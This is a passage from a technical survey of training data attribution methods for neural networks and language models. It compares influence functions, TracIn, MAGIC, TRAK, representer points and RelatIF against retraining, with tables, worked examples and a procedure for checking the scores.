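In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested influence functions on a range of networks. They began with networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian, trained on the Iris dataset of flower measurements. For the test flower with the highest loss, they took the sixth of the training examples estimated to be most influential and removed them one at a time, continuing training from the existing parameters each time.

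The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, which penalises large parameters during training, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The loss curved more sharply in deeper networks, which would make a straight-line approximation less accurate.

They then tried larger image networks. For each network, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on a test image and removed them one at a time. The table gives the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss.

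| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The small network in the first row follows the design that Koh and Liang used, so their encouraging result held up, but it did not extend to deeper networks. The advice to use weight decay has weaker support, because two of the four CIFAR-10 networks did better without it. Each figure comes from one test image and 40 removals, so a random ranking would often reach 0.16 or −0.16, and small differences between rows mean little.

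The correlation also depended on the choice of test image and training images. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.36 to 0.09 when Basu and colleagues switched from the test image with the highest loss to one with the median loss, which is closer to what a typical user would want explained. With the small network, correlations for the 100 top-ranked training images ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. They were significantly lower for 100 training images at the 30th percentile of the scores, so a developer who checks only the top-ranked images learns little about how accurate the other estimates are.

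On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test photographs, but the retraining results were themselves unreliable. Basu and colleagues had retrained for two extra passes through the data after each removal. When they ran the same two passes without removing anything, the loss on one of the test photographs changed by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph. They suggested removing groups instead. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues later re-examined both the influence functions and the validation procedures in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023).

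### Different random seeds

In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan K and Anders Søgaard tested whether influence scores stay similar when the random seed changes. They trained small networks on 1,000 images to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, changing only the seed that sets the starting parameters, and compared the scores from each pair of networks. The overlap column below gives the share of the top 10% of training images that two networks had in common. The overlap expected by chance is about 10%.

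| Method | Rank correlation between seeds | Overlap of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 19% |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 26% |
| TracIn (several checkpoints) | 0.83 | 56% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.87 | 55% |

Leave-one-out retraining, the supposed gold standard, was about as unstable as the influence function. Changing the order of the training data or the batch size had similar results. The task probably contributed to the instability. The networks were right at least 95% of the time, and many of the thousand images of 0s and 1s are interchangeable, so removing any one of them may do little more than slightly change the course of training.

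K and Søgaard recommend averaging scores over many models. With two separate sets of 20 networks, the agreement for TracIn rose from 0.75 to 0.94. For leave-one-out retraining it rose only from 0.05 to 0.13, and for influence functions it stayed near zero.

Unstable leave-one-out scores are a serious problem for a developer who wants to delete harmful examples and train a new model, because examples that harmed the old model might not have harmed the new one. The instability matters less for explaining one model's prediction. Two networks can reach the same answer in different ways, so the correct explanation for each could involve different images. The scores may be accurate for each network, but they do not support a general statement such as "this image matters for recognising 1s".

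Stability alone doesn't show that a method is accurate, since one that returned the same list for every model would be perfectly stable. K and Søgaard also planted training images with a hidden mark and a false label, which should be highly influential for test images with the same mark. On a set of handwritten letters, one of the more stable methods failed to identify these planted images. Scores from *f-INE* (2025), a newer method, varied 64% less across three training runs than those from LESS, relative to their average size, but this alone doesn't show that they are more accurate.

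### Why influence functions and retraining disagree

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that much of the apparent failure comes from comparing influence functions with the wrong experiment. They divide the gap between the estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

1. **Starting point.** The estimate describes a small move away from the trained parameters, whereas retraining from scratch may end at a different minimum.
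2. **Damping.** The constant added to the Hessian acts as a pull towards the trained parameters, and ordinary retraining has no such pull.
3. **Unfinished training.** If training stopped before the loss reached its minimum, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
4. **Linearisation.** The estimate extends a straight line from an infinitesimal change to a full removal.
5. **The solver.** LiSSA and similar algorithms only approximate the inverse Hessian.

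The three-point model illustrates the third part. Suppose training stops early, when the slope is 0.8 instead of 1, so the model predicts 0.8 for *x* = 1. Point A raises the slope. But if we remove A and continue training, the prediction rises to 0.923, which makes it look as though A had been lowering it. The rise comes from the extra training, which would have raised the prediction to 1 if we had kept all three points. The effect of removing A is therefore 0.923 − 1 = −0.077.

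Bae and colleagues define a different experiment that avoids this problem, called the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the model's current parameters, whether or not training has finished, and searches for new parameters that balance three aims: keep the predictions on the training data close to the current ones, increase the loss on the removed example, and stay close to the current parameters. For common losses, the first aim amounts to training on the model's own predictions instead of the true labels. In the unfinished three-point model without damping, removing A in this experiment lowers the prediction by 0.092. The influence function estimates a drop of 0.086.

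They tested this on several kinds of network. For each kind, they removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and compared the influence function's estimates with the results of three versions of the experiment. The table shows the rank correlations for changes in test loss on MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Continuing from the trained parameters | Staying near the present model |
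|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only twenty removals, the variation in the middle column may be mostly noise, but the contrast between the outer columns is clear. The first three parts of the gap were larger than the last two in every neural network they tried. In a small language model, unfinished training contributed most. In logistic regression, all five parts were small, which fits the good results others had found for that kind of model.

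Basu and colleagues had found that retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained parameters gave similar correlations, and they used the second method because it takes less computation. In the table above, however, the correlations from the two methods can differ a great deal.

### Whether this is the question an explanation needs

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining, and are not inherently fragile. They propose their experiment as an alternative gold standard, arguing that finding influential or mislabelled examples rarely requires exact retraining. Their argument is persuasive for a developer who wants a shortlist of suspicious scans, since a person will inspect each one anyway.

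The answer is less useful to a patient who wants to know whether her diagnosis would have been the same if the hospital had never collected a certain record. She is asking about a different training run, in which the network might have settled at another minimum and made different predictions on many other scans. The experiment penalises both, so it rules out most of what could have happened in that run.

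The size of the effect also depends on the damping constant, which the developer chooses. For the fully trained three-point model, removing C raises the prediction by 0.6 without damping, by 0.46 with a constant of 1 and by 0.15 with a constant of 10. The data don't determine which constant is right, so the experiment can't establish whether a removal would have changed a diagnosis. Such scores could accurately be captioned "these examples support the prediction in the model as it stands", but retraining is still needed to support the claim that "without these examples the model would have answered differently".

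The high correlations in the last column are also not very surprising, because Bae and colleagues built the experiment to match what the influence function approximates. The agreement therefore shows that linearisation and the solver add little error. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* interprets its EK-FAC scores the same way, as estimates of a local change to a finished model.

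### Accuracy since 2025

MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, can match retraining much better than this. Ilyas and Engstrom test it on a specific model by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that only removing training examples changes the result. When they removed random sets of 1% of the images from a ResNet-9's CIFAR-10 training data, MAGIC had a linear datamodelling score of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with adapters, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also on the right scale, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by more than a factor of ten.

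The comparison somewhat disadvantages the other two methods. TRAK averages over several models and is designed to predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, not how one particular run would respond. But users usually want an explanation of one particular model, so the test is a fair guide to how well each method would serve them.

A more important limitation is that the test removes examples at random. A random 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, which will rarely include every near-copy of a given image. The few examples cited in an explanation are chosen deliberately and may well be similar to one another. MAGIC's score also fell as the share removed grew to 20%, because the effect of the removal was no longer close to linear. A developer who wants to claim that a prediction depends on six scans should therefore remove those six and retrain, even if the method does very well on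 random subsets.

Researchers have also looked more closely at the methods that take less computation. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK's approximations mathematically. It finds that treating the network as linear introduces substantial error, but the scores can still separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones. They can lose even this ability if the gradients are projected onto too few dimensions. The formal results cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they may not apply to large networks. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* reports that its sampling method achieves state-of-the-art results at predicting the effects of retraining.

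Deng and colleagues analysed the errors of methods that estimate influence by following the training run. To measure an example's actual effect, they removed it from a single training step and repeated all later steps as before. They found that the largest correctable error came from using a formula for plain gradient descent when the model had been trained with AdamW. The table shows the rank correlation between the actual effects and the estimates from each optimiser's formula.

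| Model | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With the AdamW formula, most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps left after the removal. Scores are therefore more reliable for examples used late in training than for those used early. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate each score's error without retraining. On small networks, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error in the estimated parameters, so a developer could use it to flag doubtful scores.

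Their test is narrower than leave-one-out retraining because it removes an example from only one training step. If a model passes through the data ten times, it still trains on that example in nine other steps. The correlation of 0.84 therefore can't be compared directly with MAGIC's 0.96.

### When one number per example is not enough

All these tests assume that an example has a single effect to estimate. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) instead try to predict how the distribution of outputs across repeated training runs depends on the data. Suppose that, without a certain scan in the training data, every run gives a new patient a 50% chance of cancer. With the scan, half of the runs give 10% and the other half give 90%. The average is still 50%, but the diagnosis now depends on the random seed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report finding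 training examples that greatly change the distribution of an output without necessarily changing its mean.

They also show that, in this framework, influence functions are a limiting case of differentiating through training, even without the usual assumption that the loss has a single minimum. This is another reason the formula can be useful in networks that violate its original assumptions, though it doesn't make the scores accurate for any particular run.

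An example's influence can also change during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predicted that it could rise and fall, peak sharply when a network moves from one stage of learning to the next, and even change sign. They confirmed this in a toy model that gradually learns a hierarchy of categories, and found matching changes in language models. For example, a picture of a robin may help a network recognise a sparrow while the network is learning to tell birds from fish, but may hinder it once the network starts to tell bird species apart.

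If the robin's contribution to TracIn is +0.2 early in training and −0.2 later, the total is zero, and an explanation would omit the picture even though it affected the prediction in both periods. A score from the final parameters alone would show only the negative effect. Both scores are correct, but a developer should say which period of training a score covers.

### A procedure for checking one's own scores

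Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a scan classifier in ten minutes, and a program cites six training scans as the reason for a diagnosis. A developer can check the citation as follows:

1. Retrain on all the data with ten different seeds and note how much the prediction varies. This takes under two hours and shows how large an effect must be to stand out.
2. Remove all six scans together and retrain with the same ten seeds. Giving the scans a weight of zero, instead of deleting them, keeps the other scans in the same batches. To check the claim for the model in use, include its own seed and data order.
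3. Do the same with six random scans that have the same labels, and with six from the middle of the ranking. The cited scans should have a clearly larger effect than either group.
4. To test the scores as a whole, draw 50 random subsets and calculate the linear datamodelling score, which takes a little over eight hours. Calculate it for a simple alternative too, such as cosine similarity between hidden vectors. If the simple method does as well, the gradient calculations have added nothing.
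5. Recompute the scores with a different damping constant, random projection or checkpoint, and see whether the same scans stay at the top.

If retraining the full model is impractical, a smaller model trained on the same data can reveal some faults, but it doesn't confirm the scores for the larger one. The table lists common symptoms of failure.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
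| Extra training changes the prediction even with nothing removed | Training had not converged | Subtract the change in a control run that keeps all the data |
| The order is right but the sizes are wrong | Damping, or curvature lost with the removed examples | Use the scores only for ranking, and retrain before claiming that a prediction would change |
| Top-ranked examples pass but middle-ranked ones don't | Small effects are lost in the approximation error | Cite only examples from the top of the list |
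| The top examples change with the seed | Different models depend on different data, or the effects are below the noise | Limit the claim to one model, or average over several |
| The top examples change with the random projection | Too few projected dimensions | Use more dimensions |
| Small removals pass but large ones fail | The effect is no longer close to a straight line | Retrain without the whole group |
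| Scores change sign between checkpoints | The example's role changed during training | Report the scores by stage instead of adding them up |

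## Comparing the two kinds of example and choosing which to show

A nearest-neighbour search and an influence calculation can return different training examples for the same prediction, as they did with the five house sales. For the last layer of a classifier, a short derivation gives the exact relation between the two scores.

### The factor they share

The last layer multiplies the hidden vector *h* by a matrix of weights to get a score for each label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The prediction error *r* is the list of probabilities minus a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. If a scan is malignant and the model gives "malignant" a probability of 0.8, the error is (0.8 − 1, 0.2 − 0) = (−0.2, 0.2).

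With the usual loss for classifiers (cross-entropy), the gradient for each weight is one entry of *r* times one entry of *h*. The dot product of two examples' gradients is therefore

(*r* · *r*′) × (*h* · *h*′).

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, derive this for logistic regression, where the inputs take the place of the hidden vectors. A neighbour search uses only one factor, the similarity of the hidden vectors, as in the per-token formula for linear layers. The other factor, *r* · *r*′, depends here on how wrong the model is about each example.

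A new scan has no known label, so the calculation treats the predicted label as correct. Suppose the new scan's error is (−0.2, 0.2), and two malignant training scans are equally similar to it, with *h* · *h*′ = 1. The model fits the first one well, with an error of (−0.1, 0.1), so its gradient dot product with the new scan is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. The model fits the second badly, with an error of (−0.9, 0.9), so the dot product is 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36. The second scan scores nine times as high, although it is no more similar to the new scan and is probably unusual or mislabelled. An influence function also includes the inverse Hessian, which can change the ratio, but it keeps the error factor and so tends to give outliers high scores.

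The next table has four training scans whose hidden vectors all have length 1, as does the new scan's.

| Training scan | Probability of its own label | Hidden-vector cosine | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, malignant | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.038 | 0.95 |
| Q, malignant | 0.10 | 0.60 | **0.216** | 0.60 |
| R, benign | 0.80 | **0.97** | −0.078 | −0.97 |
| S, malignant | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.004 | **0.96** |

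Each measure ranks a different scan first. The hidden-vector cosine ranks R first, and because R is benign, it is a useful warning about a prediction of "malignant". The gradient dot product ranks Q first, the badly fitted scan. The gradient cosine ranks S first and R last. A program that shows only the top of the gradient cosine's list would therefore never show the doctor R, the most similar scan. If it also showed the bottom of the list, it would present R as the strongest evidence against the prediction.

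With two labels, the error factor is positive when the labels match and negative when they differ. With three or more, examples with different labels can also support each other. Suppose the model wrongly gives a third label a probability of 0.5 for both a malignant scan and a benign one. Their errors might be (−0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5). The dot product is +0.25 because training on either scan lowers the third label's score.

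The formula covers only the last layer's weights. The full gradient also includes every other layer, so a ranking by full gradients can differ from all three columns.

### Representer points

The same two factors can also split a prediction into contributions from the training examples that add up exactly. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved this for networks whose last layer is trained with a penalty of λ times the sum of its squared weights. When training has converged, the slope of the average loss and the slope of the penalty cancel out. The weights must then equal a sum over the *n* training examples, and multiplying that sum by a new input's hidden vector *h*′ gives

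scores for the new input = sum over training examples of (−*r* / 2λ*n*) × (*h* · *h*′).

Each training example's term is a list with one number per label. The number is positive if the example raises that label's score and negative if it lowers the score. Yeh and colleagues call these examples excitatory and inhibitory, respectively. In one case, a model labelled an antelope as a deer. The most inhibitory training images for the antelope label showed antelopes next to other animals, and were labelled in the dataset as the other animal.

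The decomposition is easy to check with the three-point model *y* = θ*x*. A penalty of λ = 14/3 lowers the slope from 1 to 0.5, so the model predicts 0.5 for *x* = 1. For squared loss, each point's contribution to this prediction is its residual (actual minus predicted value) times its *x*, divided by λ*n* = 14. The last column shows the effect of removing each point and refitting with the total penalty unchanged.

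| Point | Actual minus predicted | Contribution | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1,2) | 1.5 | +0.107 | −0.056 |
| B (2,3) | 2.0 | +0.286 | −0.167 |
| C (3,2) | 0.5 | +0.107 | −0.079 |
| Total | | **0.500** | |

The contributions add up to the prediction, but they don't match the effects of removing points. A and C contribute equally, yet removing C changes the prediction about 40% more than removing A does. Removing a point also changes how the model fits the other points and how much they contribute, and the decomposition doesn't account for these changes.

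The contributions also depend heavily on λ. With λ = 0.01, the prediction is 0.998, almost the same as without a penalty. But the contributions are about +33, +67 and −99, because the formula divides by a very small number, and these large terms nearly cancel when added. An explanation that showed only B would credit it with 67 units of support for a prediction of about 1. An exact decomposition therefore guarantees less than it seems to, because two models with nearly identical predictions can have very different decompositions.

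The theorem requires a linear last layer, a penalty on its weights, and training that has converged precisely. For finished models that don't meet these conditions, Yeh and colleagues retrain the last layer, with a penalty, to reproduce the model's own outputs. On CIFAR-10 this took less than a minute, and the retrained copy's outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the original's. But *r* is now the small gap between the copy's probabilities and the original's, and the training labels no longer enter the formula directly. A mislabelled scan that the original model has memorised can therefore get a small weight. The contributions show how the copy reproduces the original's outputs, but little about how the training labels affected the original.

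### Three tests of the measures

Hanawa and colleagues compared 14 measures on image, text and tabular data, using logistic regression and neural networks with up to 2.2 million parameters. They applied three tests:

1. **Model randomisation.** Score all the training examples with the trained model and again with a randomly initialised one. The two rankings should have a low correlation, since a measure that ignores the model can't explain it.
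2. **Identical class.** The top-ranked training example should have the label that the model predicted.
3. **Identical subclass.** Merge the original classes at random into two groups and train a model to tell the groups apart. For a correctly classified cat, the top-ranked example should be another cat, and not a frog that happens to be in the same group.

The class and subclass columns give the share of new inputs that passed, averaged over the datasets and models.

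| Measure | Randomisation | Class | Subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Relative influence (explained below) | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
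| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine. They trace the failure of the dot products and influence functions to a few training examples with extremely long gradients or hidden vectors, which these measures selected repeatedly, whatever the class of the new input. Replacing the dot product with a cosine helped in most cases. On handwritten digits, it raised the influence function's class score from 0.09 to 0.82 for a small convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, however, it raised the score only from 0.10, the level expected from guessing among ten classes, to 0.12, so long gradients can't have been the only problem there.

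As Hanawa and colleagues say, the class test measures whether an explanation is plausible. They argue that a person who reads "this is a cat because it resembles this dog" will lose trust in the model even when its prediction is right. That may be true, but Koh and Liang found that images of dogs helped a network to recognise a fish. An influence function that correctly identified those images as helpful would fail the class test, so a score of 0.372 is no evidence that its estimates of influence are wrong, which only retraining can establish.

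The gradient cosine also has a built-in advantage on this test. Its error factor depends on the new input's predicted label and each training example's label, so this factor alone favours examples with matching labels. The last-layer cosine does not use labels. A developer could give the last-layer cosine a perfect class score by searching only the predicted class, as Papernot and McDaniel did for the basketball photograph, but this would add no information about the model.

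It would also remove disagreement among neighbours, which can be a sign that a prediction is doubtful. The last-layer cosine's class score roughly followed the network's accuracy. It was 0.78 for a CIFAR-10 network with 72% accuracy and 0.99 for a digit network with 98% accuracy.

The subclass test is harder to pass by matching labels, and the error factor alone did no better than chance on it. But a network that only has to separate two groups doesn't need to distinguish cats from frogs. If it represents them alike, citing a frog to explain its prediction for a cat is faithful to the network. Hanawa and colleagues checked this by plotting the hidden vectors, and found clear clusters for some datasets but only vague ones for CIFAR-10 and for news articles. The subclass scores also varied so much between datasets that the gap between 0.753 and 0.636 is a weak reason to prefer one measure everywhere.

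Only the randomisation test concerns faithfulness, and it is easy to pass. A program that seeded a random number generator with the model's parameters and then ranked the training examples at random would pass. The threshold was also lenient, since the last-layer cosine passed even though its correlation with the random network's ranking reached 0.60 on one dataset. The test can rule out a measure that ignores training, but it can't show that a measure captures what the model learned.

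### Agreement between methods on language models

Hanawa and colleagues tested classifiers, in which the last layer ties gradients and hidden vectors closely together. A language model makes a prediction for every token, and its gradient combines all of them, so the link may be looser. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, compared 12 methods from four families on such models:

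- gradients, including one version with an inverse Hessian;
- the model's own internal states, such as the last token's hidden vector;
- text embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model built for text search;
- word overlap, including BM25.

They fine-tuned seven models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets (general instructions, mathematics, coding, reading comprehension and tracing facts). For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the methods on 1,000 random documents. In one test, they took two training documents and checked whether one method's scores predicted which document another method ranked higher, which guessing would get right half the time.

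Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for pairs of methods from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when text embeddings were paired with word overlap. For every other pair from different families, such as gradients and hidden vectors, predicting one method's choice from the other's scores gave the wrong answer more than a third of the time. The full rankings from gradients and from embeddings had negligible correlation. These patterns were broadly the same across models and datasets.

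Methods within the same family sometimes disagree too. On the general instruction data, the Hessian-based method and gradients adjusted for the Adam optimiser predicted each other's pairwise choices with only 56% accuracy. Puzzlingly, the Hessian-based scores and plain gradient similarity predict each other's pairwise choices well overall, but their full rankings hardly correlate on average. Schoenegger and Roth take this as evidence that methods can agree on pairs of documents while disagreeing on the whole list.

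A less reassuring explanation, which seems likely, is that the two methods agree on some queries and give opposite orders on others. Their test fits a separate rule for each query. Because each rule uses only one score, it can in effect only copy the first method's order or reverse it, so an accuracy of 75% implies a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about +0.5 or −0.5. If the average correlation over queries is still close to zero, the positive and negative values probably cancel out. If so, a developer who replaced one method with the other would sometimes present the strongest evidence against a prediction as the strongest evidence for it.

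Schoenegger and Roth also read 60 sets of closest matches to see what kinds of similarity the methods had found. BM25 often matched texts because they shared a standard prompt, such as an instruction to write as a certain kind of person. The gradient method tended to match texts whose answers had the same form. In one coding case, its five matches were all bare blocks of code, like the query, but only one was relevant to the problem. On the general data, refusals of unsafe requests sometimes appeared beside statements about the date when the model's knowledge ends. The subjects are unrelated, but the model learns from both when not to give a direct answer.

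The study doesn't establish which family is right, because it didn't retrain any model without the cited documents. Its results do imply that a developer who uses a fast method to shortlist documents for a slower one should take both from the same family. Otherwise the shortlist may exclude much of what the slower method would have ranked highest. Schoenegger and Roth also warn that someone could try several methods and publish only the one whose citations suit their argument. Naming the method before looking at the results would make this harder.

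### Correcting for outliers

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, kept influence functions but changed the question. RelatIF asks which training example could change the new input's loss most if the model as a whole were allowed to change only by a small fixed amount. The answer is

relative influence = influence / length of *H*⁻¹*g*,

where *g* is the training example's gradient and *H*⁻¹*g* is the change in the parameters that it causes. A second version limits the change in the model's predictions instead of its parameters. It divides by the square root of the example's influence on its own loss.

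Suppose the new input's gradient is (1,0), and two training examples would move the parameters by (6,8) and (2,0.5), leaving signs aside. Their influences are the dot products, 6 and 2, so the first ranks higher. Dividing these by the lengths of the two moves, 10 and 2.06, gives relative influences of 0.60 and 0.97, so the second ranks higher. The first example changes the model a lot, but mostly in ways that don't affect this input. Dividing by length turns the dot product into a cosine, the same remedy that Hanawa and colleagues found for long gradients. In their tests, the second version of RelatIF had a class score of 0.779, compared with 0.372 for the influence function.

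Barshan and colleagues used influence functions and RelatIF to select the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. With influence functions, the 50,000 selections included only 4,869 different images, and the model gave the correct labels of the selected images an average probability of 0.511. With RelatIF, they included 26,430 different images, and the average probability was 0.928. RelatIF's examples were therefore much more specific to each test image, and the model had learned them well.

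They also retrained a digit classifier after removing the top-ranked example for each of 100 test images. Removing the examples chosen by the influence function changed the parameters by 0.039 on average, about ten times as much as removing RelatIF's. This confirms that RelatIF picks examples with less effect on the whole model, as it was designed to do. The caption "without this example the model would have answered differently" therefore suits RelatIF's choices less well than the influence function's.

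The three-point model is an extreme case because it has only one parameter, and each example can only raise or lower that parameter. A, B and C therefore all get a relative influence of the same size, although removing C changes the prediction nearly eight times as much as removing A. RelatIF measures how specifically an example affects a prediction, but not how strongly.

Barshan and colleagues argue that citing unusual or misclassified examples "does not inspire confidence in the model", and recommend RelatIF for end users and ordinary influence for developers. This division makes sense only if outliers are a distraction. If a mislabelled scan changed the model's diagnosis, the doctor has more reason than anyone to see it, and leaving it out to protect her confidence is misleading. One solution is to show RelatIF's examples and add a separate note when a badly fitted example has a large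 influence on the prediction.

### Leaving out near-copies

The five highest-scoring examples may be nearly identical, so that the last four add little information. Several methods therefore score the examples as a group. DIVINE, by Bhatt and colleagues, maximises the total influence of the selection plus a bonus for diversity. AIDE, by Nematov and colleagues, also adds the similarity of each example to the new input. In both methods, a developer has to decide how much each part counts.

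A bonus for diversity can bring the outliers back, since an outlier is far from everything else. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, use coverage instead. They take the 100 highest-ranked candidates and look for a small selection in which every candidate has a close representative. The coverage of a selection is

sum over candidates of the similarity to the closest selected example.

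Suppose there are five candidates and room to show two. A and A′ are scans of the same patient, with a similarity of 0.95. B and B′ are routine scans of two other patients, with a similarity of 0.90. A and A′ each have a similarity of 0.30 to both B and B′. C is a damaged image with a similarity of 0 to all the others. A has the highest influence, followed by A′.

| Selection | Chosen by | Coverage |
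|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | Influence alone | 1 + 1 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 0 = 2.60 |
| A and C | Influence, then greatest difference | 1 + 0.95 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 1 = 3.55 |
| A and B | Coverage | 1 + 0.95 + 1 + 0.90 + 0 = **3.85** |

Selecting for coverage picks one scan from each pair and leaves out the damaged image. The paper's method combines coverage with influence through a setting λ (unrelated to the penalty or damping constant). At λ = 0 it uses influence alone, and at λ = 1 it uses only coverage among the 100 candidates. In the paper's example, selecting five texts by influence alone produced several with very similar prompts. Two of these remained at λ = 0.25, one at 0.5 and none at 1.

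Choosing examples for coverage can mislead readers when the explanation makes a causal claim. Showing A and B but not A′ suggests that removing A and B would change the prediction, even though A′ might be enough to keep it the same.

### Ten influential examples against ten random ones

*Compact Example-Based Explanations* also reports that the most influential examples scored far worse than random ones. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on a large set of instructions. They then ranked 86,600 of the training texts for each of 1,000 new texts, using DataInf (which approximates influence functions), LESS (which compares gradients) or BM25.

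They judged each selection by how well it could rebuild the gradient of the new text. They gave every selected example a weight, added up the weighted gradients, and measured the difference from the new text's gradient. The score compares the squared length of the new text's gradient with the squared length of this difference, in decibels. A score of 0 dB means that the selection did no better than a list of zeros, and each drop of 10 dB means a tenfold larger error. These are the results for ten examples:

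| Selection | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | −22.87 dB | −22.28 dB | +22.24 dB |
| Coverage and rank combined (λ = 0.5) | −20.26 dB | −20.21 dB | +30.00 dB |
| Random | −2.57 dB | −2.57 dB | −2.57 dB |
| Lowest-ranked | −0.14 dB | −0.14 dB | −1.01 dB |

On this evidence, a developer who uses DataInf or LESS would do better to cite ten texts at random, and better still to cite the ten with the least influence. The second recommendation is questionable. Schoenegger and Roth argue that removing the least influential examples is least likely to change the prediction, so these examples are consistent with the prediction. But by that standard, a text irrelevant to the prediction would also be consistent with it, such as a cake recipe cited for a tumour diagnosis.

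This is largely because Schoenegger and Roth require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. The rebuilt gradient is therefore a weighted average of the selected ones, and it can't be shorter than all of them unless they point in different directions and partly cancel. Suppose the new text's gradient is (1,0) and all ten selected gradients are (14,0). The selected gradients point in exactly the right direction, but every weighted average of them is (14,0), so the squared error is 13² = 169 and the score is −22.3 dB. If the weights didn't have to sum to one, a weight of 1/14 on one example and zero on the rest would rebuild the gradient perfectly.

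The length of the gradients must be the main reason for the low scores. If all the gradients had the same length, the squared error could never be more than four times the squared length of the target, and no selection could score below −6 dB. A score of −22 dB means that the averages were typically at least 12 times as long as the gradient they were supposed to match. The ranking stage normalised the gradients before computing dot products, to reduce the effect of their length, so the study selected examples mainly by direction and then penalised them for length. The lowest-ranked examples score close to 0 dB because their average is short, and a list of zeros would score 0 dB.

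The way Schoenegger and Roth compute the weights adds to the problem. They first find the best unrestricted weights, then move them to the nearest set that satisfies both conditions. When the gradients are long, the best unrestricted weights are tiny, and raising them until they sum to one makes them almost equal. Examples that should have no weight then get nearly as much as the others. Statistics in the paper's appendix fit this account, with 99% of the weights non-zero under the main procedure, compared with 35% when the weights only had to be non-negative.

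The same appendix reports that, in preliminary experiments, other constraints did not substantially change the rankings of the selection methods. This would answer the objection, but the appendix gives only statistics about the weights and no scores for the selections. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the mathematics. If the weights don't have to sum to one, they can all be zero, so the best weights never score below 0 dB. For a single example with an unrestricted weight, the smallest possible error is a fraction 1 − cos² of the target's squared length, where cos is the cosine between the two gradients. The example with the most similar direction must then score highest, and one at right angles to the target must score lowest. For a ranking by gradient cosine, at least, removing the constraint would reverse the result.

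Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether their score predicts the effect of training on a selection. They trained each model for one step on the selection and measured whether its original answer became more probable than after a step on random texts. The correlation with the score was only 0.09 over all selections but 0.58 among those above 0 dB, and they present the second figure as support for the score. The appendix reports the correlations above 0 dB separately for each method. They are between 0.48 and 0.53 for BM25, but negative on all three models for the gradient methods, DataInf and LESS, down to −0.42, which means that higher-scoring selections from these two methods tended to support the answer less.

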